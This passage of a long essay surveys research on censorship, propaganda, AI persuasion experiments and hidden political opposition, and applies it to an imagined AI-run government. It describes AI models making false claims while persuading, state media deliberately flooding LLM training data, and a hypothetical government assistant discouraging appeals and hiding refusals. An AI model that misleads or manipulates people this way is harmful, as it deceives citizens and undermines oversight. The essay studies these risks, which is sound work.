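King and his colleagues estimate that officials across China fabricate about 448 million posts a year. This estimate is less reliable than the findings about Zhanggong. They calculated that the district produced 0.53 posts a year per internet user and scaled this up to the province, then to the country, but they seem to have counted the province's internet users differently in the two steps. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to China's 618 million users gives about 328 million posts. Both figures depend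 on the rest of the country being much like this one district.

Readers didn't know which posts were official, so the posts can't have worked as a show of strength. King and colleagues think they were meant to distract people when protest was likely. The timing supports this, but the researchers could not measure whether anyone was distracted. Officials may also have written cheerful posts about martyrs simply because their superiors wanted posts of some kind.

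### Offering people the uncensored internet

Censorship can work even when people have a way around it, because many may not want the information it blocks. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), an 18-month study of about 1,800 university students in Beijing, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave some of the students a free tool for reaching blocked foreign websites. Nearly half of those who received only the tool never used it, and hardly any of the rest spent time on blocked news sites.

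For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news, first with newsletters about foreign news sites and then with small cash prizes for quizzes they could answer by reading those sites. These students went from almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to an average of 5.6 minutes a week, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*. American subscribers average about 13 minutes. The students kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of them later paid to keep their access.

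What they read changed their views. They knew more about events that domestic media had left out, expected slower economic growth and trusted the government about 21% less. They were also 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad but no more likely to plan on protesting, so the news seems to have made them want to leave more than to resist.

Chen and Yang doubt that fear had kept the other students from reading foreign news, since a few quizzes could hardly have removed that fear. They think the students had underestimated how useful the news would be, which is easy to do with a newspaper one has never read, especially if everyone nearby gets along without it. The information also spread slowly. If a student had read about a censored event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that Chinese censorship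 could survive even if many more students got free access, but might not if all of them were also encouraged to use it.

Censorship is riskier when it takes away something people already use. William Hobbs and Roberts found that when the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got tools to reach it, and some then visited other blocked websites for the first time. A slower block might have backfired less, for the same reason that Yeung's governor did better when the worst action didn't come first.

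An AI government could publish honest audits of its own decisions and have almost nobody read them. Even if the auditor found that one in twenty refusals was wrongful, the finding would have no effect unless somebody gave people a reason to look.

### West German television

People who get past censorship may not be looking for news. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal didn't reach the area around Dresden, which other East Germans called the valley of the clueless. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference in reception to compare people with and without access, based on surveys from the late 1980s that the regime had kept secret.

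Watching West German television made East Germans more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime. They watched it mainly for entertainment, and Kern and Hainmueller conclude that it made life under communism more bearable. People around Dresden, where most couldn't receive West German broadcasts, applied more often for permission to leave the country, so the difference wasn't only in what people told interviewers.

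Perhaps people who could watch West German television also learned that the West had unemployment, while people in Dresden, who couldn't receive it, could imagine the West as they liked. The channels also carried news that no East German station would have broadcast, yet on balance they seem to have helped the regime. The contentment had limits, since the regime fell soon after the surveys.

A ruler might therefore gain more from plentiful entertainment than from a strict ban on foreign media. La Boétie made much the same point about public amusements.

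### What people don't know about social credit

China's social credit systems come closer to automated government than anything on television. They are a patchwork of official blacklists, local trial schemes and commercial ratings that reward or punish people for their conduct. For example, someone who ignores a court order to pay a debt can be blacklisted from buying plane tickets. When the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed Chinese internet users in 2018, about 80% approved of the systems, which foreign critics usually describe as tools of repression.

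In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu Xu, Kostka and Cao Xun examined how information affects support for these systems. In an experiment with 750 students in three regions of China, telling participants that the authorities could use the systems for repression significantly lowered support. Telling them that the systems helped to maintain social order did not raise support, probably because they had often heard this before. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about social credit from state media were more supportive, although supporters may also be more inclined to follow state media.

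Part of the approval therefore came from not knowing how the authorities could use the systems. Most people never see digital repression because it singles out individuals. The Australians who received Robodebt bills were similarly isolated. An AI government could be popular for years with people it had never refused anything, and a poll wouldn't measure how many of them would change their minds if they met someone it had refused.

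### Rule by fear and rule by managed information

In *Spin Dictators* (2022), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that dictators have changed their methods. Rulers such as Stalin and Mao terrorised people openly. Newer ones, such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew or Vladimir Putin in his early years, held elections, allowed a little criticism and tried to convince people that they were competent. By their count, between the 1970s and the 2000s the share of new dictators who ruled mainly by fear fell from about 60% to less than 10%, while the share who relied mainly on managing information rose from 13% to 53%.

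One theory assumes that most people can't tell directly whether their ruler is competent, so they judge by their own living standards and by what they hear. A small, well-informed elite does know, so an incompetent ruler has to buy its silence or censor it. Mass violence would backfire, because people would ask why a competent ruler needed it. Peru under Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s offers an example of buying silence. Records kept by his intelligence chief show that the typical bribe to the owner of a television channel was about a hundred times larger than the typical bribe to a politician.

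This is nearly the opposite of Wedeen's Syria, where the regime gained from looking fearsome. Both accounts can be right about different rulers, but critics doubt that rulers divide so neatly into types. A ruler may need little violence because people remember earlier violence. Asad's forces killed thousands while crushing an uprising in Hama in 1982, and Wedeen notes that imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s as the regime came to depend more on the cult. Someone who counted only the victims of the 1990s could have mistaken the regime for a milder one. China is also hard to classify, because its government censors quietly and entertains people but also imprisons critics on a large scale.

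In *Propaganda in Autocracies* (2023), based on more than eight million articles from state newspapers in 59 countries, Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter argue that rulers who could conceivably lose an election need to persuade people, so their newspapers admit some failures to stay believable. Rulers who face no such risk use propaganda to intimidate. If this is right, an AI government that nobody could vote out would have little reason to keep its media credible, unless it needed people's cooperation for something else.

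Russia has since shown how quickly a ruler can switch from managing information to open repression. Within about a week of invading Ukraine in February 2022, the government had taken the country's best-known independent radio and television stations off the air and made "false information" about the army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Police detained thousands of anti-war protesters in the following weeks. Guriev and Treisman see this as a return to rule by fear. They had counted Venezuela's Hugo Chávez among the rulers who relied on managing information, but the government of his successor, Nicolás Maduro, arrested about 2,000 people after the disputed 2024 election. Critics can reasonably reply that these governments had kept the police and prisons ready all along.

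In an AI-governed society, the informed elite might consist of a few hundred engineers, auditors and retired caseworkers. Bribing or silencing them would be much easier than deceiving millions of people, and the public might never notice that they had stopped speaking out.

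## What AI adds to propaganda

A government that could influence a chatbot's answers would reach people just when they wanted to know something. A newspaper editor has to choose what to print without knowing who will read it, and readers skip whatever bores them, but a chatbot responds to a question. A tenant whose housing benefit has stopped can ask a chatbot why, object to the part of the answer that sounds wrong, and get a reply to her objection. Most of the Beijing students who could access foreign news never bothered to look at it, but hundreds of millions of people already consult chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

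### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The researchers had 19 AI models talk to adults in the UK about 707 political issues, arguing for a particular position in each conversation, and collected 76,977 responses. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points.

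Two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. In the United States, however, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The advantage of conversation may depend on how the model uses the extra turns.

Giving the British models information about a person, such as age, politics or reasons for holding a view, added less than half a point on average to their effect on opinion, although people often fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments. Facts made a larger difference. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that tried to connect the issue with people's moral values did worse than either.

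But the facts were often wrong. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining everything that made AI more persuasive would shift opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at first, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors don't seem to have helped, since a model that was told to invent information made more false claims without persuading people any better. A ruler with plenty of favourable facts might therefore persuade people just as well without lying, so long as it left out the unfavourable ones.

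Persuasive AI is also cheap. In one study, a model small enough to run on a laptop moved opinion by about 6 points. The researchers then had it write at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the version with the highest predicted effect. This raised the shift to about 9 points, roughly what a much larger commercial model achieved. Opponents of a government could use the same method, as long as they were free to run their own software.

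### Voters before an election

Opinions on policy may be easier to move than votes. Hause Lin and colleagues tested conversations about candidates in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chats lasted about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at two or three points on a 100-point scale, with about a third of it left after a month. The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the largest American shift was 3.9 points, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the two previous elections.

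In Canada and Poland, where the researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years and probably had less to learn. Russian television likewise had less effect on viewers who already knew a lot about politics. If people are easier to persuade when they know less, an AI government might persuade them most easily at the beginning, when they knew little about it.

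Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a real campaign. The results are also measured in points on a scale, so they can't be compared directly with the persuasion rates for radio and television, which mostly count changed votes.

### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. It compared newer models with several groups of humans in typed conversations about British policy, and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best of the skilled persuaders.

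| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost, apparently because the AI wrote so much more. It produced an average of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI might have much less of an advantage in spoken conversation, where it could not deliver hundreds of words almost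 instantly.

Participants were very bad at noticing when they had been misled. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied. False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

The AI could also persuade people to give money. In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends this finding to acts such as signing petitions. But conversations packed with information, which change opinions the most, seem less effective at getting people to act. It might therefore be easier for an AI government to win people's approval than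 to get them to turn out to defend it.

The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be chance. Consulting an assistant every day could renew the effect, but these experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or soon reach a limit.

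They also used paid volunteers who had agreed to talk, typically for 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign that long, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect this to limit how much AI can persuade people outside a survey. A government that ran its benefit offices through a chatbot would find it easier to get people talking, but those who came to ask about their rent might not stay to discuss who should rule.

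### What chatbots learn from state media

A government can influence a chatbot without owning it. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced how this affects chatbots' answers.

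They compared about 190 million Chinese-language documents from an open collection of training text with news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or had approved for a propaganda app. They found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with those articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had been copied elsewhere, where a reader might not recognise it.

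To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained an existing model further on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The original model had answered that China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the retrained model answered that China was a democratic country.

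Companies rarely reveal their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial chatbots by asking them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but found no such difference on subjects unrelated to China. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly within their borders, answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

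The pattern across countries is only a correlation, and people may write more kindly about their own government for other reasons. But the training experiment makes state media a likely cause, at least in the Chinese case. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Waight, Yang and colleagues repeat several of the tests on newer models in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a website that accompanies the study.

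Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional, but others may be trying to exert it on purpose. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations of a Russian network called Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to attract readers. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, filtered Russian propaganda out of their own data. Small languages may be easier to flood with propaganda because less other text exists in them. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

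Someone who asks a chatbot about the mayor can't see that a sentence in the answer came from her press office, whereas people who read the newspaper owned by her brother know whose paper it is and can discount the praise.

### Campaigns caught in use

Covert campaigns that use AI have been less impressive than the experiments. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one run from Russia and another from Iran. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen publications. The operators' comments on social media drew little engagement. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI gave the articles a 4 and the comments a 2 on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, where 6 is the highest.

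The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, its local employees wrote much of its published research themselves and apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. After a Polish news report about one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

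Most of this is old-fashioned deception. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* adds that they even asked it to find events they could take credit for. Some of the people they misled may therefore have been their own bosses.

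An earlier campaign from China tried to exploit worries about data centres' effect on energy prices. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that the campaign had spread much beyond its own accounts. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it notices, and more careful operators may be using other companies' models. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign propaganda, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

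These failures are consistent with the experiments. An unsolicited comment from a stranger under a news story gets a second or two of attention, while participants in the experiments read and replied for several minutes. The Iranian articles did better because they reached the readers of real publications. A government in power already has an audience, and if people relied on its AI for advice, it could reach them without inventing journalists.

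### A ruler that is also the adviser

In an AI-governed society, a tenant might ask the same system that refused her claim whether the refusal was correct. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. Asking the ruler's own assistant about the ruler would likewise provide no independent check.

The assistant could mislead her without anyone intending it. If the model that decides her claim also answers her questions, and it gets the rule about stepchildren wrong in its decision, it will probably make the same mistake when she asks about the rule. She might reasonably take the matching answer as confirmation.

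An AI assistant's advice could also affect the evidence other people use to judge the government. Suppose an AI benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, and everyone who appeals wins. Perhaps 600 people would appeal if the assistant explained how, but perhaps only 50 would if it said that appeals take four months and most people don't bother. The government could then truthfully announce that appeals overturned only 50 refusals all year, and the assistant could quote that figure to the next person who asks.

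This is especially a problem for a ruler whose main claim to legitimacy is good results, because people would learn about those results largely from the ruler. Even if the AI were honest and governed well, its popularity would be weak evidence of that, since a dishonest AI with the same control over information might be just as popular.

Competition between AI companies is the most obvious safeguard. In the example of the 100 countries, honest journalists reduced support for bad rulers, and an honest rival chatbot could do the same. But competitors can share a slant if their models learn from the same text. Waight and colleagues found more favourable answers in Chinese from both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's, although neither company is accountable to the Chinese government. A state can also regulate every model on its territory. China's rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive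 content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. And a rival chatbot would have no more access than anyone else to case files that the government kept secret.

Many people distrust AI and the companies behind it, but this general wariness doesn't appear to protect them much from being persuaded by it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI* describes an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a model that argued against it. The conversations reduced their confidence in the belief about equally whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

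Suspecting the AI of taking sides is a better defence against persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when they believed it was politically biased. An AI ruler's committed opponents would probably discount what it told them, as Ukrainians with strong pro-Western views discounted Russian television. But ChatGPT was correcting real misconceptions, so suspicion also kept people from learning something true. Similarly, a tenant who believes nothing her government's AI tells her would still not know whether to appeal.

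AI may also help people detect a ruler's propaganda. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to check hundreds of thousands of claims in their 2025 experiments, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Waight and colleagues used AI to compare thousands of answers in different languages. A tenants' association could do something similar by sending the government's assistant invented cases and looking for a pattern in its advice. People are so bad at spotting false claims by themselves that these checks could help considerably, provided that the checking model didn't come from the same supplier as the government's assistant or learn from the same official text.

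Such a test would show whether the assistant gave consistent advice, but auditors would need the case files to find out how many real claims the benefits office had wrongly refused. Human auditors could read only a small sample of the files, while a model could go through every refusal in the country within days. Rule by AI could therefore in principle be easier to audit than any earlier government, provided the government handed over the files.

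## Why opposition stays hidden and then appears suddenly

Defenders of an AI government would be wrong to conclude from a lack of protests that people had accepted it, because people who dislike a government usually keep quiet. The government's case files would not show how many people wanted it gone either, though they could show how many claims it had wrongly refused.

The absence of protest is weak evidence that a population is contented. As a made-up example, suppose a contented population has no mass protests in 98% of years, and a secretly hostile one has none in 95%. An observer who initially thinks the two equally likely should, after ten years without mass protests, raise her estimate that the population is contented from 50% to only 58%.

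Even well-informed observers have misjudged a calm country. In September 1977 a CIA study called Iran an island of stability, and sixteen months later the shah fled. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) recounts that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. In December 1978 his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April.

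### What people want and what they say

The economist Kuran explains such surprises by preference falsification, in which social or official pressure leads people to publicly express a political view they don't privately hold. A person's private preference is what she would choose in a secret ballot, and her public preference is what she tells other people. Someone who has rationalised a government's rule has changed her private preference, so she isn't falsifying it when she praises the government.

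In Kuran's model, people weigh what a public position does for their reputation against the discomfort of lying. Imagine a clerk in an AI-governed city who would like human government back. While everyone around her praises the AI, joining in earns her goodwill worth 8 points, but lying costs her 5, which leaves 3. If she spoke out, she would not have to lie, and the company of other opponents would be worth 1 point for every 10% of the population that had joined them. She will therefore go on praising the AI until opposition passes 30%. A colleague who minds lying more, at a cost of 7, will speak out at 10%. (In the full model, the goodwill also shrinks as the government loses supporters, so both would switch a little sooner.)

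Neither of them asks whether speaking out would bring the government down, because Kuran assumes one person has too little influence to affect the outcome.

Discontent can therefore grow unseen for years. If the AI cut the clerk's pension, she might lose 6 points by lying instead of 5, and she would speak out once public opposition reached 20%. But she would behave as before while nobody else was speaking out. Kuran compares imaginary societies in which nobody publicly opposes the government. In one, too few people privately want change for any surge of opposition to last. In another, everybody would end up joining the opposition once people believed that more than a fifth of the population had done so. An outsider who saw only public behaviour couldn't tell these societies apart.

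This is also a weakness of the theory, which depends on private feelings that nobody had measured beforehand. It explains a surprising revolution very well afterwards, but it can explain a calm decade just as easily.

### One person's threshold

A person's threshold is how many others must already be protesting before that person joins. The clerk's threshold is 30% of the population. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

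Suppose the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2. The first person breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nothing more happens. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first square and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Yet 99 of the 100 people are the same, and the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference no survey could detect.

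Real thresholds are unlikely to form such a neat sequence, but more natural patterns can be just as fragile. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r(t) is protesting now, the share protesting at the next step is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the protest stops growing when the two are equal. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the protest stops at about 4 people. If it is 13, practically everyone joins. People in the second crowd are no more rebellious on average, but slightly more of them are willing to go early.

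Real people also behave less consistently than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such details, and so more predictable. In Granovetter's second square, someone who normally needs two companions might join after seeing one because she is in a bad mood, and the rest would follow.

### The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig

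East Germany looked calm for 36 years before the protests of 1989. Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) reports that half a million people took part in a revolt in June 1953, that the regime put it down violently, and that mass demonstrations were then unheard of until the autumn of 1989. In Leipzig, a small congregation had met at St Nicholas Church on Mondays since the early 1980s to pray for peace. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* reports that around 1,200 people gathered there with banners on 4 September 1989.

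Lohmann counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations, starting on 25 September. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched, although many feared that the security forces would shoot. The forces let them pass. More than 300,000 people came on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened.

Thresholds explain part of this growth, since each Monday that ended without bloodshed made the next one look safer. Lohmann (1994) argues in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* that people also learned from the turnout. Each East German knew her own complaints about the regime but could only guess how many others shared them until she saw the size of the crowds. A crowd of 70,000 is especially informative if people had expected 10,000, or if it is full of ordinary families, since known dissidents would have come anyway. The demonstrations continued in waves until 1991, but they dwindled as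 people had less to learn from them.

In the late 1980s, a research institute that polled young East Germans anonymously recorded a steep fall in how many identified with the state. The regime kept such results secret. They were good evidence of hidden discontent, but nobody could have predicted from them that the regime would lose control in October 1989.

Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in 1990 to find out why people had risked protesting. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* reports that political discontent was a major reason for taking part, but economic discontent was not. Opp also argues that the protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. Lohmann doubts that the survey can show this, because respondents already knew they had won when they said how much influence they had expected to have.

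She also shows that people can have good reason to protest without overestimating anything. In her example, ten people would each gain 1 if the regime fell, which takes at least three protesters. Each would lose something between 0 and 1 by protesting, and knows only their own loss. If they all expect the others to stay at home, they all do so too. But if each expects the others to protest whenever they would lose less than about 0.28, it makes sense for each to do the same, and the regime falls about 57% of the time. The ten people want the same things and face the same risks in both cases, so you could not tell which outcome to expect even from a perfect survey of their wishes.

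### How to count people who won't speak openly

Pollsters can use list experiments to try to measure risky views without identifying the people who hold them. Respondents report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

Suppose researchers want to know how many people in an AI-governed city would like human government back. They randomly divide 1,000 residents into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and agrees with 1.5 of them on average. The second sees the same three plus "I would like human government back", and agrees with 1.9 on average. The groups are otherwise alike, so the extra 0.4 should come from the fourth statement, which means about 40% agree with it. If only 15% had said so when asked directly, another 25% would seem to be hiding their view.

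A resident who answers "4" reveals that they agree with every statement, including the sensitive one, so the researchers have to choose harmless statements so that few people agree with all of them. The method is also imprecise. With 500 people in each group, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 30% and 50%.

### Support for Putin

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 (*Is Putin's popularity real?*, 2017). In one survey, people given a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while people whose list also included Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% when interviewers asked directly. They concluded that Putin's ratings were largely sincere.

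*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) repeated the work and found that the gap had grown to between 9 and 23 points. Increased fear could have explained the change, since the security services had recently poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and police had arrested him on his return to Russia. But the researchers also tested figures whom Russians had little reason to lie about, such as Fidel Castro of Cuba and the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

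| Politician | Survey | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 79% or 81%, depending on the list |
| Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 40% or 44%, depending on the list |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, a Communist candidate | June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
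| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

Few Russians can have been afraid to criticise Castro, yet in March 2021 his measured support fell about as much as Putin's when people were asked through a list instead of directly. People seem to undercount when a list is longer, which researchers call artificial deflation. Frye and colleagues therefore think Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested, although they can't rule out some lying. They write that without the comparisons to Castro and Brezhnev, they might have made very strong and very wrong claims about how many Russians were hiding their views.

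Navalny's result is harder to explain. If lists lower everyone's measured support, his true support was above 23%, and some Russians were concealing it. Another possibility is that some respondents picked numbers at random, which pulls every estimate towards 50% and could explain why Putin's figure fell and Navalny's rose. But random answers would also have raised Grudinin's figure, which fell.

Ordinary polls still put Putin's approval at 85% to 87% in 2024, according to IStories (2024).

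### Support for the Chinese Communist Party

Truex (2025) writes in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* that every survey he has seen with direct questions reports high support for the regime. He cites an online study by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, in which about 95% of respondents supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but support was only 65% to 70% when estimated with a list experiment. Other researchers have found a much smaller gap or none.

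Artificial deflation could account for some of the drop in Xi's support, but it can't explain why the lists raised the figure for fear. Nearly 40% of respondents indicated on the lists that fear kept them from protesting, while fewer than one in ten of those unwilling to protest gave that reason when asked directly. Random answers could have moved both figures towards 50%, but they would explain the whole change only if well over half of the respondents had answered at random. Some people were therefore probably hiding their views, though it is hard to say how many. The study may have missed others, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either.

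*The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) used face-to-face interviews and a much larger sample. In a 2015 list experiment with more than 12,000 people, 23.4% trusted county officials. In a separate survey a year earlier, which used a direct question, 37.8% did. The direct question used a 0 to 10 scale and counted 6 or more as trust, so the difference in wording may account for part of the gap.

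Li and colleagues' finding about welfare matters more for an AI ruler. When interviewers asked directly, people with health insurance or a pension reported more trust in officials than people without them did. In the list experiment, that difference disappeared. Some recipients may have felt they ought to sound grateful. If so, high approval ratings among the people an AI government had helped wouldn't prove that good results had won them over. The same doubt applies to the surveys that Besley, Dann and Dray used to link economic growth to trust in government.

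The Russian and Chinese studies differ too much to show that Chinese people hide their opposition more than Russians do. Frye's team sent interviewers to people's homes, while Carter's team surveyed people online, and people may be more willing to criticise a county official than a national leader. Truex thinks that support for the Chinese Communist Party is broad but that surveys almost certainly overstate it.

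### Students who stayed away from a bigger protest

Even an exact count of hidden opponents would not reveal what they would do if they learned about each other. In Granovetter's model, a larger crowd can draw more people in but never deters anyone. Davide Cantoni, David Yang and their colleagues tested this in Hong Kong.

For Cantoni, Yang and colleagues' *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), the researchers asked university students whether they planned to attend an upcoming protest against the government and how many others they expected to go. The day before, they told a randomly chosen group the truth about other people's plans. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to attend, and those who learned that it would be lower became more likely to. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, which was the answer to the question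 in the title of an earlier version, *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*

The students may have felt that a large protest could succeed without them. This contradicts the simple threshold model, but perhaps only for fairly safe protests. Hong Kong's large annual marches were still legal at the time, so a bigger crowd gave each student little extra protection. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, marching with 70,000 people instead of 700 could have made each protester much less likely to be killed.

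Both motives can operate in the same protest. In Battaglini and Palfrey's model in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, early protesters encourage others by making success look likelier, but people also have a reason to wait and let others take the risk. A slow start can then discourage everyone. The balance may also depend on who is protesting. In a German experiment described by the research group ECONtribute, expecting many people from their own side made left-wing activists 5.8 percentage points more likely to demonstrate and right-wing activists 6.1 points less likely.

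People can also get into the habit of protesting without becoming more opposed to the government. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. A year later those students were more likely to attend another, although their political beliefs had not changed. Protest turnout is therefore an unreliable measure of opinion, both when crowds are growing and when nobody is protesting.

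### What surveys could reveal under AI rule

Researchers can tell roughly whether a government has many hidden opponents and whether the penalties for speaking out are rising or falling. They can't predict when people will start to speak out, because that depends on what people expect each other to do and on small events such as who turns up first. They also can't assume that people ever will. Many unpopular governments have lasted for decades, but researchers write more about the ones that fell.

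In an AI-governed society, direct questions would measure the preferences people express publicly, particularly if the government's own assistant asked them. A list experiment, which asks people only how many statements they agree with, could also fail in a way that it doesn't today. Suppose the four statements are that a resident cooks, cycles, gardens and wants human government back, and she agrees with three. If the government already knows from her purchases that she cooks and cycles but never gardens, it can work out that she wants human government back. The method protects people only if nobody can work out their other answers, so researchers would need statements about things no computer had recorded, or a way to collect answers without names.

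Changes over time would be easier to interpret than any single figure. Frye and colleagues can't say exactly how popular Putin was in 2021 or 2022, but if their lists lowered the estimates of his support by about the same amount both times, his support did rise after the invasion of Ukraine. Researchers who repeated the same list every year under an AI government could similarly notice hidden opposition growing, even if they never knew its true size.

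Like the man Teslo described, some people who sincerely support AI rule might do so only because they fear something worse. Researchers could find out by asking supporters whether they would still choose AI rule if a safe human government were available.

Publishing the results could also change what people do. If the clerk read that 40% of the city wanted human government back, she might speak out, expecting enough people to join her. Others might decide, like the Hong Kong students, that the opposition didn't need them. A government that suspected it had many hidden opponents would have a strong reason to ban independent surveys rather than risk encouraging them.

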